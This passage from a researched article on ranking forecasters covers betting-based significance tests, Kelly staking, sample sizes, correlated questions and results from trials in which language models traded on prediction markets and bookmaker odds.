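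Shared questions rule out circular results only if the evaluator compares average scores. If the evaluator counts topics won, A still beats B by two to one, B beats C and C beats A. Averages avoid this because they are on a single scale. If A's average is better than B's and B's is better than C's, A's is better than C's. Wealth under Kelly's rule has the same property on shared questions: if A has twice B's wealth and B has three times C's, A has six times C's. Khosravi and Huo exclude battles because pairwise preferences don't have to follow a common scale. Gu and colleagues say they assume that preferences aren't circular when they use certified results to infer others.

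### What the difficulty adjustment assumes

In a study of seven language models, *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment as

adjusted score = Brier score − the question's difficulty + average difficulty.

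For dataset questions, ForecastBench estimates difficulty from forecasters who answered several questions. If C scores 0.10 on one question and 0.20 on another, the second looks 0.10 harder. Suppose A scored 0.08 on the easier question and B scored 0.16 on the harder one. Subtracting 0.10 for difficulty gives B an adjusted score of 0.06, which is 0.02 better than A's. This assumes that the second question is 0.10 harder for everyone and that C was equally skilled on both.

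The chain of comparisons linking two forecasters can be long. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger compared GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, with superforecasters who had answered in July 2024. They relied entirely on intermediate models to link the two.

For market questions, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. The adjusted score therefore measures how far each forecaster beat the market, and comparing forecasters who answered different questions is fair only if the market was equally easy to beat on both sets. Dominus found that the market was easier to beat on questions where it did badly. When its squared error rose by one unit, the average forecaster's rose by only about 0.67. A forecaster who happened to get many such questions would look too good. Correcting for this improved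 the superforecasters' adjusted score only slightly, from −0.0173 to −0.0179, too little to reverse the comparison with AI. Dominus also cites simulations by the Forecasting Research Institute in which rankings by the adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores. The adjustment is therefore much better than using raw scores, but it lacks a betting test's guarantees about error.

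### Ranking forecasters in a live tournament

Khosravi and Huo's method suits the Brier score, although its stakes are smaller than ideal. If A says 80%, B says 60% and the true probability is 80%, the stake that maximizes growth is about 1.19. The method's largest stake, 0.5, achieves about two-thirds of that growth. Arnold and colleagues sometimes divide each score difference by the largest value it could have had given the two forecasts. This allows larger stakes, but it gives every question the same maximum influence and so changes what it means for a forecaster to be the best.

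The other requirements don't suit a live tournament well. In Metaculus's spring 2026 contest, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, but the professionals answered only 99 of them, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. An evaluator ranking people and bots together has to use those 99. Khosravi and Huo's rules allow forecasters to leave early, but not to skip questions and come back unless they make up the ones they missed.

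New entrants also cause difficulty because each adds orderings that nobody has been testing. Khosravi and Huo suggest reserving part of the permitted error for future models. For example, the organisers could allow a 2.5% chance of error for the first season's list, 1.25% for the next, and so on, keeping the total within 5%. Each season would then be a new contest with a fixed list.

The order in which questions resolve is harder to fix. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far are skewed towards short time horizons. The company has an interest in the comparison, but any tournament in which questions resolve by date will have this bias. Suppose A is better at questions about next week and B is better by the same margin at questions about next year. The bet on A could reach its threshold before any of the long questions resolve, and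 the method never withdraws a certified result.

If each question resolves before the forecasters make their next forecasts, a weaker guarantee still holds. With the Bonferroni correction, the wealths can show that A was better than B at least some of the time, whatever the order of the questions. But such results can be circular, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, so they don't produce a ranking unless the forecasters' order is the same on every question.

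Choe and Ramdas's intervals for the average difference between two forecasters work better for live tournaments, because they allow questions in any order and any change in skill. Twenty forecasters make 190 pairs. If each pair's series of intervals has at most a 0.026% chance of ever being wrong, the chance that any of the 190 is ever wrong is at most 5%. The evaluator can then count the pairs whose intervals exclude zero and work out ranges of ranks as before. These ranges describe average performance on the questions resolved so far, and they can move in either direction as more resolve. If questions overlap, the evaluator still has to keep separate accounts or wait for the open ones to settle.

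Evaluators can meet the original requirements by using questions that have already resolved. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) asks AI systems to forecast from a past date, using an archive to research each question. Organisers of such a test could give every system the same questions in random order and drop systems once their positions in the ranking were clear. The guarantee would hold even if the outcomes depended on each other, because it would rely only on the random order. However, it would cover performance only on that set of questions, and a system whose training data included the answers could rank first without forecasting. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) considers live questions the ideal test, but they can take months or longer to resolve.

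## How many questions a comparison needs

If one forecaster is better than another, betting will eventually show it. The number of questions needed depends mostly on how much their accuracy differs. The best systems now differ so little that comparing them often takes thousands of questions.

### The growth rate

Suppose every event in a contest has the same true chance x. Forecaster A says x, while B is off by d and says x + d. The expected gain in the logarithm of A's wealth relative to B's is then, per question,

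x ln(x/(x + d)) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − x − d)) ≈ d² / (2x(1 − x)).

This is the growth rate. *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance* (2023) calls it the e-power of a test and traces the idea to Kelly and Breiman. After n questions, the wealth ratio is roughly e raised to the power of n times the growth rate. The ratio has to reach 1/α to keep the risk of error below α, so the number of questions is about

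ln(1/α) × 2x(1 − x) / d².

If events have a 50% chance and B is off by 5 percentage points, the growth rate is 0.005. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so A needs about 600 questions to reach 20 times B's wealth. If B is off by only 2 points, A needs about 3,700. Detecting an error of the same size takes fewer questions when events are unlikely. If the true chance is 5%, A needs about 520 questions to reach 20 times B's wealth when B says 3%, and about 880 when B says 7%.

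With twenty forecasters, the Bonferroni threshold is 7,600 instead of 20. The number of questions needed is proportional to the logarithm of the threshold, so it only triples, to about 1,800 for an error of 5 points.

These are averages for independent questions, and individual contests vary widely:

| Contest | Threshold | Average | 10% finish within | 50% finish within | 90% finish within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
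| Two forecasters, B off by 5 points | 20 | 600 | 190 | 460 | 1,200 |
| Two forecasters, B off by 2 points | 20 | 3,700 | 1,200 | 2,900 | 7,500 |
| Twenty forecasters, B off by 5 points | 7,600 | 1,800 | 900 | 1,600 | 2,900 |

Someone who plans for the average will therefore quite often run out of questions before getting an answer.

These figures are all for rejecting the claim that B's probabilities are correct. Showing that A is better than B takes about four times as many questions, because under the Brier score the bettor has to beat the midpoint of the two forecasts, 52.5%, instead of B's 55%. The midpoint is half as far from the truth, which cuts the growth rate of the bettor's wealth to a quarter. The averages above rise from 600 questions to 2,400, from 3,700 to 15,000, and, with twenty forecasters, from 1,800 to 7,100.

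A better test wouldn't need many fewer questions. In *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove a lower bound for tests that keep the error below α and are certain to detect a real difference eventually. On average, such a test needs at least ln(1/α) questions divided by the growth rate against whichever version of the null hypothesis is closest to the truth. In the example, that version is a true chance of 52.5%, so the minimum average is also 2,400 questions. They also prove that an evaluator who doesn't know the size of the gap needs more questions, by a factor that grows very slowly as the gap approaches zero. Their bounds assume independent observations from a single distribution, which is an easier setting than any real tournament.

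### The price of checking at any time

A conventional test of B's 55% needs about 615 questions to have an 80% chance of rejecting it when the true chance is 50%. The betting test may need 870 for the same chance of rejection, but it can stop early, so an evaluator who gives up at 870 will use about 505 on average. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) reports similar results from simulations of a different problem, where the anytime-valid tests required a larger maximum sample than a conventional test but no larger a sample on average.

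The loss is greater if the evaluator can't exceed the conventional sample size. In an example with 2,676 observations from *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), a conventional test had a 95% chance of detecting the effect, and the anytime-valid test had a 73% chance. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, report a larger gap, with a 90% chance of detection for a conventional test and 44% for a betting test. They estimate that betting tests often need nearly twice as many observations to match conventional ones.

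Holmes and Walker propose an alternative that needs only about 2% more observations. It starts from a conventional test with a planned final sample size. After each observation, the evaluator calculates how likely that test would be to reject the null hypothesis at the end if the null hypothesis were true from then on. When this probability is high enough, the evaluator can stop and reject. The method needs a fixed end date and a way to simulate future data under the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that B's probabilities are correct, and B has already answered all the questions, the evaluator can simulate outcomes from B's answers. Simulation is harder if the null hypothesis is that A is no better on average, because that claim doesn't determine how likely any event is.

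For rankings, the loss depends on when the evaluator checks the results. Khosravi and Huo compared their method with the strongest conventional one at a planned check halfway through each of six sets of test questions. Their method certified at least as many differences on five sets and was four percentage points behind on the sixth. Conventional methods certify more differences at earlier checks.

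### What real contests can detect

Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* describes a simulation in which one forecaster knew the true probabilities and others saw them with random noise. The true probabilities ranged evenly from 0 to 1, and the outcomes were independent. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a conventional test found a significant difference less than half the time. In a tournament of 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time. A forecaster with half as much noise, who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average, did so about 24% of the time.

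The growth rate gives nearly the same answers. If the growth rate is g, the probability that the better forecaster is behind after n questions is roughly Φ(−√(ng/2)), where Φ is the normal distribution function. Against the forecaster who was off by 6.5 points, g is about 0.02, so the better forecaster has a 24% chance of being behind after 50 questions. The table applies this formula to contests of several sizes, for events with a true chance of 50%. The summer figure comes from Metaculus' *FutureEval*, which announced 300 to 500 questions.

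| Contest | Questions | Chance that a forecaster 5 points off beats a perfect one | Same, 2 points off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus Cup | about 50 | 36% | 44% |
| FutureEval, bots against Pros, spring 2026 | 99 | 31% | 42% |
| FutureEval, bots only, spring 2026 | 297 | 19% | 37% |
| FutureEval, bots only, summer 2026 | 300–500 | 13–19% | 33–36% |
| FutureSearch's generated questions | 1,499 | 3% | 22% |

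The rankings in these tournaments are informative, but the order of neighbouring places is mostly luck. In the spring bot tournament, the top ten bots had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9, and *FutureEval Spring Results* gives confidence intervals for them that were about 8.5 points wide on average. Teams are no easier to compare. With as much variation as Metaculus found in spring, a conventional test would need about 1,700 shared questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points, the size of that season's gap. Detecting a gap the size of the summer's would take about 38,000.

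Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculate the sample size for a contest in which AI agents try to beat prices on Polymarket, a prediction market. They call the market's Brier score minus the agent's the agent's edge. On one question, the variance of this difference is 4q(1 − q)(b − p)², where q is the true chance, b the market price and p the agent's forecast. For events with a 50% chance and forecasts 15 points away from the price, a conventional test has an 80% chance of detecting these edges:

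| Edge in Brier score | Predictions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

The figure of about 350 is optimistic, because an agent that differs from the market by 15 points can only have an edge of 0.02 if its forecast is within a point of the truth and the market is about 14 points off, on every question. In a simulated season of 350 predictions, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's best three agents had edges of 0.003 to 0.005, and none was significantly better than the market. They suggest that 140 predictions are enough to start drawing conclusions about rankings, but by their formula, 140 are only enough to detect an edge of about 0.03.

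The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates that telling a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions. For FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, a team of AI agents wrote 14,073 candidate questions about late 2025 and kept 1,499. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a Brier score of 0.134, and GPT-5 had 0.149. When the company resampled the questions 10,000 times, Gemini 3 Pro came first every time, and GPT-5 came second in 99.1% of the samples. The order was this stable because the gaps between the models' scores are large. Detecting a gap of 0.0006, like the one between the best AI system and the superforecasters on ForecastBench, would take far more questions.

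A reader of Metaculus's post asked whether anyone should care about a difference that can't be detected with 100 questions. Metaculus replied that being consistently off by ten points matters, and that even this is hard to detect. The reader's doubt is reasonable for smaller errors. Someone who must pick one of two forecasters can pick the current leader without waiting for proof, since a wrong choice does little harm when the two are close. Proof matters more to someone who wants to announce that one system has overtaken another.

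### Questions that share a cause

Metaculus asked whether each of fifteen countries would confirm a case of one strain of mpox before 2025. Most of the answers depended on whether the virus spread widely, so the questions measured forecasting skill less well than fifteen unrelated ones would have.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent observations n correlated ones are worth:

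n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The paper applies the formula to repeated answers from one language model, but it holds for the average of any equally correlated quantities. In a contest, ρ is the correlation between A's lead on one question and its lead on another. If ρ is 0.05 for every pair, 100 questions are as informative as about 17 independent ones, and adding more questions can never raise that number above 20. Correlation matters less when it is confined to small groups. If 1,000 questions fall into groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group and none between groups, they are as informative as about 360 independent ones.

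*ForecastBench* (2024) treats questions as independent in its statistical tests. It says this may make the results look more certain than they are, but that the effect is probably small because the questions come from many fields and sources. That is reasonable when questions share a local cause, such as one country's election, but a war or a financial crisis could affect questions in many fields at once. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) provides standard errors for clustered questions, which account for this dependence if the evaluator knows which questions to group together.

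Forecasters are easier to compare when their scores are correlated. If A beats B by the same small amount on every question, the difference is clear even when both scores vary widely across questions. This is why *ForecastBench* compares models question by question instead of checking whether their separate confidence intervals overlap.

Metaculus handles related questions by giving them less weight. In a group of N logically related questions, each gets a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1), so three questions count as 1.5, fifteen count as 3.75, and sixty-four count as about 6. In Metaculus's first bot tournament, weighting moved one bot from 13th to 6th, largely because it had done badly on three related questions about geomagnetic storms. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th. Metaculus takes these large changes as a sign of how noisy a leaderboard is even with more than 100 questions, and acknowledges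 that reasonable people could choose different weights.

Weights can also protect a betting test from dependence between questions. The evaluator raises each question's wealth factor to the power of its weight before multiplying. If the weights in each group add up to no more than 1, and each group resolves before the next one opens, the product is still an e-process, however the questions within a group depend on each other. In the earlier election example, each of the eleven seats would get a weight of 1/11, and A's false evidence would shrink from a ratio of 23.7 to 1.33. Metaculus's weights add up to more than 1 in every group of two or more questions, so they don't provide this guarantee.

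### Choosing questions on which forecasters disagree

No money changes hands on questions where two forecasters agree. Suppose A's probabilities are all correct, and B agrees with A on 80% of questions and is off by ten points on the rest. If every event has a 50% chance, A needs about 730 questions to reach 20 times B's wealth, or about 150 if the organisers use only questions on which they disagree. Since AI systems can answer thousands of questions cheaply, an organiser could collect forecasts on a large pool and pay to resolve only the informative ones.

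Choosing which questions to use can invalidate tests of some claims but not others. If B's probabilities are correct, every bet against them is fair, whichever questions the organiser chooses. Choosing questions also doesn't invalidate a test of the claim that B is at least as good as A on every question. The organiser may use the forecasts and all earlier results to choose, but must choose before learning anything about the outcome that the forecasters didn't know when they answered. Dropping a question because the news has made its answer obvious would invalidate the test.

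Selecting questions by the size of the disagreement can reverse the result when the claim is that A is better on average. Suppose that on 10 questions A is right and B is off by 20 points, and on 90 questions B is right and A is off by 8 points. B has the better average Brier score over all 100, but an organiser who uses only disagreements of more than ten points will see just the 10 questions on which A is better. Using every disagreement avoids this problem, because it leaves out only questions with identical forecasts, which add nothing to either side's lead. The organiser could also resolve all the large disagreements and a random tenth of the small ones, counting each small one ten times.

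When there are many forecasters, the questions that separate one pair may not separate another. Under Khosravi and Huo's ranking method, organisers can't choose questions based on earlier results, so they have to settle on the set in advance.

### When forecasters converge

So far A has always been exactly right. When both forecasters are wrong, the growth rate is approximately

(B's error² − A's error²) / (2x(1 − x)).

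Suppose two forecasters bet on events with a 50% chance, and forecaster A is off by 4 percentage points while forecaster B is off by 5. A needs about 1,650 questions to reach 20 times B's wealth. If both halve their errors, A needs about 6,600, so forecasters become harder to rank as they improve, even when their relative skill stays the same.

In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, the five best of eight AI agents already had Brier scores between about 0.173 and 0.183 on 287 questions, and some agents adjacent in the ranking were only 0.001 apart. If two such agents' forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points on events with a 50% chance, detecting that 0.001 gap would take about 62,000 questions, according to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula.

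Whether the best systems will stay this close depends partly on how much forecasts can still improve. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks there is little room for improvement. The study found that the markets' root mean squared error was only 3% lower than that of simple statistical models for American football games and 6% lower for film revenue. If motivated traders could reduce the error so little, the rest may be irreducible.

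Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched, so any forecasting method would gain little. Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated this objection. They found that even in games between a strong team and a weak one, markets had only a small advantage over a model based on past wins and losses. Alexander isn't convinced, because informed forecasts of sport improve on a constant 50% by about 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus Pros improve on it by 0.13 on world events. This shows that world events are more predictable than sport, but not how much forecasts of them could still improve, since the Pros have already achieved the 0.13.

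Alexander uses analogies to estimate how much forecasting can still improve, on a scale where professional forecasters score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. AI would reach 56 if it improved on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, and 65 if it improved by as much as the elite forecasting team Samotsvety improved on earlier superforecasters. An analogy with chess, in which computers can now give champions a handicap of more than two pawns, gives 85. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top humans. He admits that the figures rest on napkin maths, and the range from 56 to 85 suggests that they are very uncertain.

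*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* offers more direct evidence about the room for improvement. Its best agent's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of a constant 50% forecast. On 76 questions, about a quarter of the set, the agents did worse on average than that constant forecast, with or without access to search. These numbers alone don't prove that there is room to improve, because even a perfect forecaster does worse than 50% whenever an unlikely event happens. But the records of the agents' research show mistakes that better reasoning could have avoided. Some agents trusted a rumour on social media over a newer official statement, and others applied a correct fact to the wrong case. In other cases, such as a film whose opening nearly everyone overestimated, the published evidence was misleading.

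The two views imply very different sample sizes. At Alexander's lowest estimate, when the market probability is 50%, the best possible AI would give an average probability of 54% to the events that go on to happen. A calibrated forecaster can achieve this by giving 64% to about half of such events and 36% to the others. Its Brier score would be 0.02 better than the market's, and a betting test would need about 290 such questions on average to show that it was better. If Reeves is right and the difference is closer to 0.001, the same test would need about 6,000 questions, even if the AI's probabilities were exactly correct.

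## What happened when AI models were made to bet

Most trials so far have had AI models bet against a market or a bookmaker, and few have had them bet against each other. The models usually lost money. Their losses are hard to interpret as a measure of forecasting skill, because in several trials the models also chose which events to bet on, how much to stake and when to sell.

### Trading on live markets

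Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave each of six models $10,000 of real money to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received the current prices and its holdings, could search the web, and decided whether to buy or sell. All six could trade in the same 29 series of markets and could put at most 15% of their account into any one market.

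| Model | Return | Trades | Settled positions that made money |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | 30.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | −20.0% | 424 | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 15.4% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the ranking mainly to the models' accuracy. Apart from GLM-4.7, the models rank in the same order by wealth as by percentage of winning positions. But that percentage is a poor measure of accuracy because it depends on the price paid. If shares are fairly priced, buying at 90 cents will win nine times in ten and buying at 10 cents will win one time in ten. The trial has no Brier or log scores to compare with the returns.

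Trading costs and timing also affected the results. A share that costs 50 cents to buy might sell for only 48, which matters because the models closed between 51% and 83% of their positions before the outcome was known. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February. Five days later it lost 9% of its account in about five hours, when several related positions settled against it. It was first in the ranking in mid-February and second in March. Zhang and colleagues say the differences between models don't come from luck, but they give no significance test for the ranking. Weather markets made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions, so a few unusual days could have hurt many bets at once.

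From 9 February the same models traded real money on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange for markets. They lost only 1.1% on average. Grok 4.20 made money on 71% of its settled positions but lost 1.85% overall, while GLM-4.7 made money on 10.5% and lost only 0.09%. Grok 4.1 Fast, which came last on Kalshi, had the best return of the six on Polymarket because it made no trades there.

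Four newer models traded imaginary money for three days in March. On Kalshi, GPT-5.4 gained 1.2% from five trades, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.1% and GLM-5 lost 4.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no trades there but gained 6.0% on Polymarket. Zhang and colleagues warn that chance could explain differences of about 5% over such a short period. The imaginary trades always went through, but real orders often failed because nobody would take the other side.

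### A season against the bookmakers

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had models bet on a simulated replay of the 2023–24 English Premier League season, using real bookmakers' odds. Each model started with the equivalent of £100,000 and wrote its own prediction software using data on past matches and players. It had to place at least one bet, of a penny or more, on each of 120 matchdays. The bookmakers' margin was about 5.3%, so a bettor who knew no more than they did would lose about 5p per pound staked. Each model played the season five times.

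| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Log score behind the bookmakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 0.080 |

The models rank in the same order by wealth and by log score, except that the top two tie on log score. Grady and colleagues calculated log scores only on bets the models placed, so the scores also depend on which bets each model chose. The difference in returns between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.21).

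The size of the losses depended heavily on how the models sized their bets. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results ranged from a 34% profit to bankruptcy on the same matches. Six of the 25 runs ended with no money. In seven runs, the model wrote code for Kelly's rule but never used it. In one of these runs, Kimi K2.5 accidentally put 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. In one GPT-5.4 run, the model concluded that it couldn't beat the bookmakers and bet pennies for the rest of the season. That was a sensible way to protect its money, but it meant that its wealth was no longer a measure of how good its forecasts were.

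When a past season is replayed, the models may also remember its results. In one run GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew Manchester City had beaten Burnley 3–0, but still followed its statistical model. Grady and colleagues had told the models to bet by fixed rules and found no sign of cheating in the records they examined. They plan to run a live version once models start to do well.

An earlier version of the paper also covered Arcee Trinity, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, bringing the total to eight models. Trinity placed no bets in two of its three runs, so not all eight lost by betting badly. A search in December 2026 found no KellyBench results for newer models. Both this trial and *Prediction Arena* took place before AI systems matched the best human forecasters in mid-2026, so the losses are weak evidence about current systems.

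### Does profit measure accuracy?

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object to judging forecasters by trading profit, as *Prediction Arena* does. They argue that profit mixes accuracy with timing, stake size and risk-taking. A model with correct probabilities can lose money by trading at the wrong moments. A model with no special knowledge can also make money by betting heavily on near-certainties. For example, a trader who buys one 95-cent share in each of ten independent events, each with a 95% chance of happening, has a 60% chance of winning every bet and making a profit. Their contest, Foresight Arena, collects only probabilities, keeps them sealed until a deadline and grades them with the Brier score.

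An evaluator can use a formula to turn each probability into a bet, so that the forecaster doesn't choose the stakes or timing. *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (2021) did this with *The Economist*'s forecasts of the 2020 US election, calculating what a bot that used them to place bets would have earned on the exchange PredictIt.

*Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2025) applied the same test to the 2024 US elections. It compared three statistical models with a prediction market on the presidency, the popular vote, fifteen competitive states, eleven Senate races and thirteen House races. For each model, an imaginary trader who believed its probabilities bet against the market. All three models lost to the market on the presidency, but some clearly beat it in less visible races. The results depended on how much risk the trader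 would take, but the ranking of the models stayed the same over a wide range of risk preferences. These were conventional election models, not LLMs, but the method works for any source of probabilities.

*Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* also gives a reason to prefer this test to an average of daily Brier scores, which can reward a faulty forecast that moves towards the eventual outcome and then back. Crane and Strumpf (2026) describe a likely case in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*. After the Democratic convention in August 2024, Nate Silver's model adjusted Kamala Harris's polls down by one or two points because candidates usually get a temporary boost from a convention. Her polls didn't rise, so the model's probability of a Trump victory drifted up for two weeks and then back down. Because Trump won, this temporary rise improved the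 model's average score. A trader who bought Trump shares as the model's probability rose and sold them as it fell would have gained nothing if the market price had stayed the same.

Crane and Strumpf ran their own version of the test against Kalshi's prices in the last month of the campaign. Each day, the imaginary trader bought one share of whichever side was underpriced according to the forecast. Returns are in cents per dollar staked.

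| Forecaster | National: Brier | Return | All states: Brier | Return | Senate: Brier | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | +73 | 0.040 | +11 | 0.090 | +5 |
| UK bookmakers | 0.179 | +33 | 0.047 | −13 | – | – |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | – | 0.041 | – | 0.090 | – |
| The Economist | 0.252 | −100 | 0.046 | −1 | 0.108 | −7 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | −92 | 0.053 | −8 | 0.094 | +5 |

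Crane and Strumpf point out that the two rankings agree on the national race. That agreement was almost inevitable, because there was only one outcome and whoever gave Trump a higher probability did better on both measures. The rankings start to differ when there are more outcomes. Across all the state contests, the bookmakers had a better Brier score than FiveThirtyEight but a worse return. In the Senate races, FiveThirtyEight had a slightly worse Brier score than Kalshi, but a trader who relied on its forecasts would have made money betting against Kalshi.

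FiveThirtyEight did best in 24 House districts, where it scored 0.192 against Kalshi's 0.241 and a bettor who believed its forecasts earned 58 cents per dollar. People had traded only $236,000 in those markets, compared with $168 million in the two main national contracts. Profit therefore also depends on how much competition a market has, which is another reason to be careful when models choose their own markets.

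### Which staking formula to use

The Senate result shows that a formula doesn't always make profit a measure of accuracy. Suppose a trader buys f − k shares when the forecast is f and the price is k, so that larger disagreements lead to larger bets. Crane and Strumpf tried staking in proportion to disagreement too, and got the same order of forecasters. If x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the profit is

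(f − k)(x − k) = ½ × (market's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score) + ½ × (f − k)².

The last term is never negative, so this rule gives forecasters a bonus for disagreeing with the market. A forecaster can be further from the truth than the market and still make money, as long as it is on the right side of the price. Buying one share has the same weakness, but Kelly's rule doesn't. Here are two forecasters who bet at a price of 60 cents on events with a true chance of 65%:

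| Forecast | Expected Brier score against the market's | Average profit on one share | Growth per bet under Kelly's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.0024 better | 5 cents | +0.5% |
| 80% | 0.0200 worse | 5 cents | −5.4% |

Both forecasters are right that the share is underpriced, so both make 5 cents. But under Kelly's formula, the second forecaster stakes half its wealth each time and steadily goes broke. The reply to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov is therefore correct for Kelly's formula, which ranks forecasters by log score when each answers the same questions once. Simpler formulas only stop models from choosing their stakes.

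Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, provide a test with LLMs. Their contest, Prophet Arena, gave 23 models the same news and market prices for each of 1,367 events, about three-quarters of them in sport. The models supplied only probabilities. A formula then spent $1 in every market on the side where the forecast was higher relative to the price. The paper highlights five models:

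| Forecaster | Brier score | Rank | Money back per $1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 1 | $0.943 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 2 | $0.864 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 3 | $0.909 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 4 | $0.883 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 5 | $0.805 | 5 |
| Market price | 0.187 | – | $0.899 | – |

All five models lost money. The best and worst models are the same by Brier score and by return, but Grok-4 falls from second by Brier score to fourth by return. Chance may explain this, since the 95% intervals for the returns extend 4 to 10 cents on each side. The betting formula may also contribute, because a dollar buys far more shares when they are cheap. If a share costs 2 cents, a model that gives the event a 3% chance buys 50 shares with a dollar. If the true chance is 1%, the model loses half its stake on average, although its error of two percentage points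 adds only 0.0004 to its Brier score. Many such bets could give a model poor returns even if its forecasts are otherwise good.

### Stakes as a sign of confidence

Letting a model choose its own stakes may help people judge when to trust it. Todasco (2025) tested this with an imaginary currency in a pilot study, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*. Three models predicted whether six other models would correctly answer each of 100 maths and logic questions. In half of the runs they only made predictions. In the other half they started with a million coins and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds.

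The models were right 81.5% of the time with coins and 79.1% without, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.089). However, larger stakes went with more accurate predictions:

| Stake in coins | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| over 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

The stakes showed which predictions the models were more confident in, but they were poorly sized. The models staked almost nothing on 871 even-odds bets that won 74% of the time, although bets with that win rate are extremely favourable.

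Todasco also found that accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points from the first round to the last with coins and by only 2.9 points without them (p = 0.011). Part of that difference arose because the models with coins started about four points behind. They may also have learned a simple rule, which was to bet on four of the six models under study and against the other two. Those four each answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, while the other two answered 22% and 38% correctly. Always following that rule would have been right about 86% of the time, close to the 87% that the models with coins reached in the last round.

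Nobody took the other side of these bets, so the models could easily make large profits at even odds, and the average balance grew to 6.7 million coins. Even here, the most accurate model did not finish with the most coins. Grok 4 was correct 82.2% of the time and finished with 6.3 million coins on average, while Qwen 3 Max was correct 81.9% of the time and finished with 8.2 million.

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, had models wager against each other. Each model gives a probability and a wager, and the average of the probabilities, weighted by the wagers, becomes the group's forecast. A model's payout is

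wager × (its score − a baseline from the other models' scores − c × wager),

where c is a constant that makes large wagers expensive. If a model expects to beat the baseline by an amount A, its best wager is A/(2c), so a model that expects twice the advantage should wager twice as much. Under an older version of the scheme, the best wager was either nothing or the maximum, which says little about how much weight a model deserves.

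Each language model's wagers are set by a small neural network, not by the model's own reasoning. The network takes the model's internal activity as input and learns from past payouts how much to wager. Luo and colleagues tested the scheme on four sets of exam-style questions and one set of forecasting questions. The models' combined predictions were about as good as those from methods that centrally learn how much weight to give each model. The trial measures both forecasting and stake sizing, since a model has to bet more on the questions where it is better than the others. The scheme is designed to combine forecasts, so the trial doesn't establish which model is the best forecaster.

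### A long contest between AI forecasters

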